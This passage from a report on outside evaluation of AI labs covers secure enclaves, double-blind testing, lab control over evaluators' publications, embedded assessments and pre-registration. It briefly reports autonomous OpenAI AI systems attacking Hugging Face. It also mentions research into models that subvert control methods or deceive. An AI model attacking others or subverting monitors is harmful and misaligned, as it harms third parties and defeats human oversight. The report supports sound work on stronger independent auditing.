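A user who checks all this still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which keeps the lowest layers of software secret, and assume it isn't colluding with the company that operates the computer. Earlier generations of secure hardware also had security flaws. Attestation is still a big improvement on the first two pilots, in which an owner could have run different code or made up the results without the researchers knowing. An enclave that runs nothing until both sides approve also stops the owner from looking at the answer before deciding,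 as Owen did. The lab then has to guess which queries will hurt it, unless it has already run similar tests.

But attestation covers only the code that ran. If a lab approves seven of an evaluator's ten tests, the enclave can produce seven valid proofs that contain no trace of the other three. Better proof that each answer is true therefore doesn't prevent selective oversight. The 2024 trial gave both sides a log of the actions within the project. Such a log could help an evaluator show which requests a lab had rejected, if the contract allowed the evaluator to publish it, but it would miss any that the lab had already rejected by telephone.

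A proof about the evaluator's code also doesn't establish that the lab uploaded the right model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that a lab may gain from submitting one version for testing and selling another, because what makes a model commercially useful can make it do worse in an audit. Suppose a lab uploads a cautious version that refuses any question about viruses, and sells a more helpful one. The approved code runs as agreed and the signature is genuine, but the result is weak evidence about the product.

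Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. An enclave could calculate one from the weights it receives, but customers would need similar proof that the public service was using the same weights. Brundage and colleagues mention techniques that might detect a significant change to a model from its answers alone, though researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

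### The double-blind tests of a Google model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, meaning an evaluation in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and it ran in an enclave on Google's own cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) identifies it only as a Gemini Flash-Lite.

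Two evaluators tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from a reserve that MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had never used on any model. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

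The enclave was designed to keep prompts from leaking, not to stop labs refusing tests. If a lab sees an evaluator's prompts, the prompts may end up in the training data for its next model, by accident or on purpose, which would inflate that model's score. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models tested. Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and on labs' promises not to record prompts, and the enclave replaces much of that trust with encryption.

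Either side may also hide parts of its code, which was not possible in 2024. The software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. In principle, an evaluator can then be confident that the lab's hidden code isn't copying the prompts, and the lab can let an evaluator's code run without reading all of it.

Google could not fully meet this standard. Some of its software for running Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with public equivalents would have been too much work for the project, so not all of the code could go through inspection or the automatic check. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the computer's operator, which here was the company under evaluation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases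 the trust placed in Google. They come from Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute, so they were assessing their own system, but they are open about these weaknesses. Their report shows that such a test is possible but doesn't give the model's scores.

| Pilot | Hidden from the evaluator | Hidden from the owner | Who approved the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, 2023 | Viewing and recommendation data | Nothing | Dailymotion |
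| EleutherAI | Training documents | Nothing | EleutherAI |
| Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | Weights (in fact public) | Biology questions (in fact public) | Both sides |
| Google with AVERI and the Singapore institute, 2026 | Weights and some of Google's code | Prompts and responses | Both sides |

In the double-blind design, code runs only if both sides approve it, so the owner can still refuse any question, a power Beers and Toner noted in the earlier deployments. The evaluator can also veto code, which lets it keep its prompts away from code it doesn't trust, but this doesn't offset the lab's power to prevent a test.

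Beers and Toner also argue that this technology stops owners from using privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for keeping researchers out, and that legislation could make owners accept important research they would rather decline. The argument is strong for data like Dailymotion's and for small models, but weaker for the largest models, which evaluators most want to test. The enclave slows computing by less than 5%, but the Google test used a single H100 chip, and the largest models need clusters of chips. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves on that scale to future work, so a lab still has a fair technical excuse for not putting its largest model in one.

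### Does hiding the prompts prevent selection?

Hiding the prompts takes away the lab's most precise way to control the audit. Google never saw the prompts, so it could not remove those it expected its model to fail. But a lab will usually know the subject of a test, if only because both sides have to agree to run it.

Suppose the evaluator's 100 queries come in five sealed sets of 20. Four sets would reveal 2 problems each and the fifth, on cyberattacks, would reveal 12, for a total of 20, as before. The lab can't see the queries, but it knows that its model is weak on cyberattacks, so it refuses that set. The evaluator runs the other 80 queries and finds 8 problems, a rate of 10%. This is half the true rate of 20%, though closer to it than the 6.5% found when the lab could refuse individual queries.

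If the sets had no labels, the lab would have to refuse one at random. The rate would be 10% one time in five and 22.5% otherwise, for an average of 20%. An evaluator could therefore gain a lot by hiding each set's subject as well as its prompts. A lab might fairly object that it needs to know in advance whether a test will draw out instructions for making a biological weapon.

The lab also chooses which model to upload. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators need a version without safeguards to measure the most a model could do, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. A lab has reason to guard such a version closely, since it would also help criminals. But if the lab supplies only the public version, evaluators will mostly measure how well the safeguards work, even with the best secret prompts.

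Flash-Lite had been publicly available since 2025, so results from 2026 could not have affected the decision to release it. The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off. In a double-blind test, a lab that did this would not know whether the results so far were good or bad, but it could still end a test it had come to regret.

Approval takes staff time, which limits how many tests an evaluator can run. The 2024 trial took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and the participants spent all but 71 seconds preparing, reviewing and approving the evaluation. At that rate, approving 100 queries one by one would take about 45 hours. The two sides would no doubt approve queries in batches, but a shortage of staff at the lab could still reduce the number of tests in an audit.

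The two sides also agree in advance on who receives the results, and the code they approve determines whether those results are full responses or only totals. AVERI's staff received the model's responses and did the judging themselves. If they had received only a total, they would have had as little information as the evaluator in the EleutherAI pilot. The contract determines whether an evaluator may publish the results, as it does for evaluators who work inside a lab.

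A lab with control over publication could run a secret test many times and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading lab tried 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the top scorer. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will be about two standard deviations too high on average. Sealed prompts would not prevent this, and all 27 runs could have valid attestations. An evaluator who took part in every run would at least know how many there were.

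Hiding the prompts and responses also kept Google from seeing which prompts its model had failed, so Google could neither fix those failures nor check whether AVERI's staff had judged the responses correctly. If an evaluator scores harmless answers as dangerous, a lab that can't see those answers can't show that the report is wrong. The evaluator can show the lab some of the failed prompts afterwards, but it may then have to retire them, because the lab could train on them.

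## What control do AI labs keep over outside evaluators' reports?

An evaluator needs a contract with the lab, whether it tests a model in an enclave or at the lab's offices, and that contract determines what the evaluator can publish. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, but OpenAI published extracts from some of its own in November 2025, and a year later several evaluators publicly described their new terms. Over that year, the labs gave up much of their control over whether reports are published but kept a good deal of control over the evidence in them.

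### A written veto

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with outside groups that tested models before release. An evaluator could use its results in research and academic publications if the use was non-commercial, revealed nothing confidential without permission, and had OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause did not limit it to those grounds, so it effectively had a veto over the whole report.

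The definition of confidential information gave OpenAI further control, because it included anything an evaluator produced using a model that was still unreleased when the evaluator wanted to publish. If an evaluator finds in June that a new model often lies about its work, and OpenAI decides in July not to release it, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI makes an exception. Anyone trying to judge how often OpenAI's training produces dishonest models would therefore see results only for the models it chose to release. The effect on customers is small, since they will never use the unreleased model. One extract ended the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but most models are obsolete by then.

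The definition also covered the contract's terms, so an evaluator who wanted to warn readers about OpenAI's veto would in principle have needed OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI named METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 as an example of work it had reviewed in this way. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that METR's redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI. According to Sato, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, and the missing material sounds minor. But one published report is weak evidence about how OpenAI used its veto in general.

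### Redactions without a note

By the spring of 2026, METR had obtained better terms for its exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four could veto the public report, but any of them could withdraw silently. METR also held back some unflattering claims.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it described as a subjective judgement. According to the report's opening statement, no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions except where noted. METR also disclosed that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, without any note in the text. If there is no note, readers can therefore infer that METR thought nothing decisive was missing,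 but the companies may still have removed material.

Anonymising a finding can protect a company almost as well as removing it. If a report states that one of four companies has poor controls, a customer learns that the industry has a problem but not which supplier to avoid. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It may have had to do so to get four rivals into one report, and METR wrote that the companies had given it more direct access and more editorial independence than companies had in earlier exercises. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

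METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. For a review published in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what the public version left out. METR also obtained evidence in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents several times.

In one of these reviews, published in May 2026, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions in a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. Anthropic then gave METR a confidential supplement for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The supplement contained the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with respondents, an internal review of the report and some results of its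 monitoring for signs of faster research. In this case, at least, METR did not lose its access after criticising Anthropic publicly, and the criticism may have helped it get more evidence.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, after details of the attack had emerged, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

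Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that, in private negotiations, both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The labs feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals.

Labs have reason to worry about the security of what they share with outside evaluators, because the same few organisations evaluate several competing labs and hold secrets that many people would like to steal. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a lab's security team would still want to know what METR had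 changed before sending it anything valuable.

One of the people who spoke to Reuters described two measures under discussion. Lab employees might observe the evaluators as they worked, and a lab might bar evaluators embedded there from working at another lab at the same time. An observer could notice someone copying a file, but an engineer may be less willing to admit a problem to evaluators when a colleague from the security team is in the room. The second measure would protect secrets, but it would also limit evaluators' recent experience of other labs, which they need to tell whether one lab's methods for supervising its AI agents are unusually weak.

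Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, if a lab has found a way for its models to largely train their successors, the method is both a trade secret and the main reason to worry. A lab can redact it in good faith and still remove the most important part of the report.

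The report describes terms the labs had sought, and Reuters noted that the talks had changed quickly. Anthropic published its approach two days later and OpenAI followed on 16 November, so readers can compare what the two labs sought with what they agreed to.

### What the labs agreed to

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools. It has no veto over METR's conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish.

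OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

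| Lab and evaluator | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Internal tools and systems, with access comparable to an employee's | Its conclusions, without a veto. Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did and whether the findings depend on the missing material. |
| Anthropic and its other evaluators | Less than METR | Less freely than METR |
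| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | Two reports, subject to redactions and requests for delay. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Results for released models only, subject to redactions and requests for delay. Transluce can list the access it asked for and did not get. |

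All of these improve on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, most obviously because the evaluators can tell readers about the restrictions. A later section covers how much that helps.

OpenAI's influence now comes mainly from deciding what outside evaluators can examine. In METR's case, OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour during the run that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to carry out, so it does not need OpenAI's approval for each question about the run. But it would need a new agreement to follow a suspicious result into a different run. To OpenAI's credit, its largest run is a sensible place to look, and a company that wanted an easy assessment would probably have offered a smaller one.

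OpenAI decides whether to grant any additional access Transluce requests. OpenAI also approved each staff member Transluce would send, after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, so at least one body outside the company's management will know what the public version leaves out.

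The 2025 restriction on unreleased models still applies. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results for that model. If it found few problems in four released models and serious ones in the internal model, its public report would cover only the released models. The committee would learn about the internal model's problems, but customers, officials and other researchers would not, even though OpenAI's staff may be using that model every day.

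### Facts that need the lab's confirmation

Apollo agreed to an unusual restriction on publishing what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees. It can publish such information only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the fact independently, according to terms from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week in October, Apollo cannot report this on the engineer's word alone. It can search the logs for proof, if it is allowed to examine them, or ask OpenAI for a company attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it still can't reveal what the engineer said.

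This rule lets the lab decide, one fact at a time, whether evaluators can use information they have no document for, and the lab also decides which documents they can see. The rule is still defensible, because the engineer may have misremembered the week or may be repeating a rumour, and a published mistake could do OpenAI real damage. A good evaluator would want to check the claim even without the rule.

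OpenAI also keeps some control over conversations between its employees and outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps when an assessor already knows whom to ask for, but it is less useful for an employee who wants to report something quietly.

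Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". The academics who worked with Meta had a similar difficulty, because the company's researchers answered precise questions but rarely volunteered anything. A team that could read staff messages would learn of problems it hadn't thought to ask about. It would also see many private conversations and commercial plans, so OpenAI had an ordinary reason to refuse.

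### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce wrote that its access during its own pilot was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded the same about the programme as a whole. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable work, but thought it had retreated from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of commitments that AI companies had signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

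The four organisations do different jobs. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers so that they can improve safety, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than five billion dollars. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. The work may be useful, but a consultant's published findings deserve less weight than an auditor's.

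OpenAI defends the programme by saying it is new. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Transluce supports part of this defence, since it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

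The dispute with Apollo suggests that the restrictions matter in practice. Apollo had planned to cover training, testing, internal use, and whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research. Researchers at Nightingale thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

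OpenAI had described the assessment as having two stages, so it may have meant to start with a narrow scope. But a clean result for one part of one model's training would reveal very little about the other parts or other models. Apollo's complaint is useful because readers will know about this limit before the report appears. It also shows that at least one evaluator is willing to criticise the lab in public while still working in its offices.

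### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

The most important test of these arrangements so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems do more of the work of building better ones, progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise. Only someone inside a lab can see how much of that work AI already does.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. That is roughly half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

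METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

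Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now works at twice its old speed, it would work at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

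Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. This right was broader than the one EconoTimes described in October, possibly because the assessment had begun two months before Anthropic announced its new approach. Anthropic used the right to remove most of the key evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described in general terms every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

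The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure about it. Readers therefore also have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means, whereas with a single clear measurement they would only have had to trust METR to report it honestly. They can't ask another expert to look at the same material.

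The published range of benchmark results, from 1.1 to 2.9, is about as wide as METR's stated uncertainty, so a sceptical reader can see roughly where the headline figure comes from. The published benchmarks are less useful for checking METR's claims about why progress has accelerated and how dangerous it is.

### A factor of two

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from that version to calculate that progress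 had sped up by a factor of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators.

The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and it matched Anthropic's best guess. But a reader told that something has not yet doubled would probably imagine an increase of about half, and would not know that the company thought it might already have doubled. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

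METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

This episode is a good argument for giving evaluators access to private documents, even if they cannot publish most of them. Without that access, outsiders would not have known that a version expressing more doubt existed. The disclosure of this difference also counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company determined to hide its uncertainty would have tried to block publication of those passages.

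### A request from Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment by 4 December. Anthropic could instead explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic did neither. Its reply, White's *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), gave the same reason for every redaction, that it removed commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other AI developers. White wrote that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and considers them serious.

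That agreement lends the conclusions some support, because Anthropic has seen all the evidence. The support would be stronger if the conclusions were clearly against the company's interests. Reuters reports that the leading AI companies are seeking enormous valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. Some investors would be pleased to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed.

In a letter under the same title, Byrne (2026) replied that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety, and asked for a copy in confidence. This criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, because there is a safety reason as well as a commercial one for keeping the details from competitors. Details of how one lab has used AI to speed up its research could help other labs do the same, and many people worried about safety want to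 avoid a faster race. Amodei had publicly called for companies to slow down.

Both reasons apply less strongly to a parliamentary committee, which is not building a rival model. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and MPs have less experience than METR of handling a lab's technical secrets. But Anthropic had already accepted some of this risk when it gave METR access. As a compromise, a few members or advisers could read the text in a secure room without taking copies. Whether the lab should choose between such options is a separate question.

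### What the public learned anyway

METR's assessment had an effect despite the redactions. AP (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The story left out METR's qualification about well-specified tasks, but it gave a wide audience information that had previously come only from rumour and company statements. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that improves itself, and some people called for new regulation. If METR had refused to work under Anthropic's terms, Byrne's committee would have had no document to ask for.

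METR could perhaps have held out for better terms. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need the labs' money, but it still needs their cooperation. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial assessments, and all of them have given it access and free use of their models. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether refusing redactions would have led to a stronger contract or to no assessment at all.

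Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" labs' safety claims is premature, because the claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. Writing six weeks before the Anthropic assessment appeared, Cotra said evaluators should instead investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

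Cotra gives several reasons for this. Labs seldom share details privately with competitors, so they learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what they publish. Scientists outside the industry, who do not profit from faster development, need the same information to help set standards. Published evidence also exposes poor evaluators, which makes it harder for a lab to hire a lenient one and present weak work with a confident conclusion.

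The first of these reasons conflicts with Anthropic's defence of its redactions. Cotra wants competitors to read the evidence, and Anthropic removed it so that they could not. Each position makes sense for some information. A better method of detecting misbehaving agents does more good if every lab has it, whereas a better method of automating research may only make every lab faster. However, a single internal document can easily contain both kinds of information.

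Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code, and Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. Readers of the Anthropic assessment are much less able to interpret its findings. An attack on another company probably involves fewer trade secrets than a lab's research methods do, so some of the difference may come from the subject rather than from how open the two labs were willing to be.

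## Does pre-registration prevent selective auditing?

In December 2026 Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment to one part of one model's training. If someone else held a dated copy of Apollo's original plan, readers could check which parts were dropped. Pre-registration creates such a copy, because a researcher deposits the questions and methods with a third party before anyone knows the results.

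A lab can still refuse a registered query, but readers can see that it is missing. In the earlier example, the lab refused 23 of 100 queries, and the other 77 revealed 5 problems. A reader with the full list knows that all 100 would have revealed between 5 and 28. That range is wide, but a reader who sees it won't mistake the reported rate of 6.5% for the result of a complete audit.

Registration also protects the lab, because an evaluator who has registered a pass mark of 80% can't quietly raise it to 90% after the model scores 85%.

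### When heart trials had to name their main outcome

Most of the evidence on pre-registration comes from medicine. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition of publication. One aim was to stop researchers from measuring many things and presenting whichever turned out best as the main result. If a drug that does nothing is tested on 20 unrelated outcomes, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to help with at least one.

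Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

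Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials might have counted as successes, close to the rate among the earlier trials.

But registration started for every trial at once, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused it. They mention that ordinary care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and that the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo.

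In a few of the trials on their list, the main outcome was death from any cause, which is hard to redefine afterwards. Three of the five such trials before 2000 found a benefit, and none of the four later ones did. This suggests that part of the overall fall had nothing to do with how investigators chose outcomes, though the numbers are tiny and an investigator could still have made death the main outcome after seeing the data.

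### Accepting a study before the results exist

Some psychology journals publish registered reports. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports with a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers, looking at the first hypothesis tested in each. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

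The gap is far too large to be luck, but registered reports differ from standard papers in several ways. The journal can't reject a paper for a disappointing result, the reviewers may have improved the design, and researchers may choose the format for claims they already doubt, such as a famous finding they want to retest.

Pre-registration seems to do less without the journal's promise. In 193 pre-registered psychology studies, 69% of the results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but adjusting for sample size made no difference. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and Toth and colleagues (2021) found fewer positive results among pre-registered studies, but both included registered reports in that group.

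This suggests that a lab's promise not to block publication, if made before anyone has results, may matter more than the dated plan.

### Plans that nobody checked

Registration often fails because nobody compares the published report with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed guidelines under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

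Of the 67 trials, 58 broke these rules. The trial authors correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Goldacre and colleagues treated a change as correct if the trial authors declared it.

The journals received a correction letter for each of the 58 trials and published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and JAMA published none. The evidence was in public registries, but most readers of the trial articles would not have heard about the discrepancies.

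*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined the results of dozens of similar checks and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Authors may have disclosed some of these, since many of the checks did not record disclosure. In an experiment mentioned in the review, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies. Giving busy people the plan may not be enough unless comparing it with the publication is part of their job.

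Some registrations are too late or too vague to show whether a trial changed its main outcome. Of the 559 published trials in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, 92 were registered after the study was over, and another 74 had no clear main outcome in the registry. Of the 389 trials with a clear outcome registered in advance, a third had changed it by publication. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 27% of 285 trials on digestive and liver disease.

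Voluntary registration does not guarantee careful reporting either. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only four of the pre-registered papers (28%) had followed the plan or disclosed every deviation. That sample was small, but the share was even lower, at 18%, in an earlier sample from the journal *Psychological Science*.

An AI audit therefore needs a checker as well as a registry. Goldacre's team took one to seven hours to check each trial, so a similar check would add little time to an audit that lasts weeks.

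### Pre-registration in AI evaluation

Very few people pre-register AI evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects published information about 635 AI benchmarks. The tool has a field for a link to a pre-registration, which was empty for every benchmark. This probably understates how often people pre-register, because the tool draws on existing databases and documents that may not have been designed to record such links.

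Several proposals aim to change this. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out that developers have a strong incentive to report only the benchmarks on which their systems do well, and that the documents leading labs publish with new models give very little information about whether the labs ran tests they did not report. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, an evaluator deposits a plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting data and explains every deviation from it in the final report.

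*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that venues publishing AI research should require pre-registration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) would accept a softer rule, in which authors who don't pre-register must justify that choice and reviewers ask how many versions of the model and prompt the authors tried. These proposals mainly address choices that the tester makes, so an audit also needs to record what the lab refused.

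Readers often can't tell what counted as a pass. *PRML*, a Manifund fundraising page for software that timestamps evaluation criteria, describes the developer's survey of 29 case studies from a testing scheme backed by the Singapore government. The scheme asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds, but the developer could work out the rule for passing in only three cases. The developer has an interest in finding this problem, but published a document-by-document record that others can check.

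*norregel* (2026), which tests language models on dated figures in Norwegian law, shows why someone other than the researcher should date a pre-registration. Its author published the plan on Zenodo, a public repository, on 16 October, 13 minutes before a model answered the first trial question. The author had also promised to publish the list of models before any result, but published it the next day, after finishing the runs and the analysis. The paper discloses this, and the author had recorded the list privately before starting. But outsiders can't use a private record to confirm that the author didn't drop a model with awkward results.

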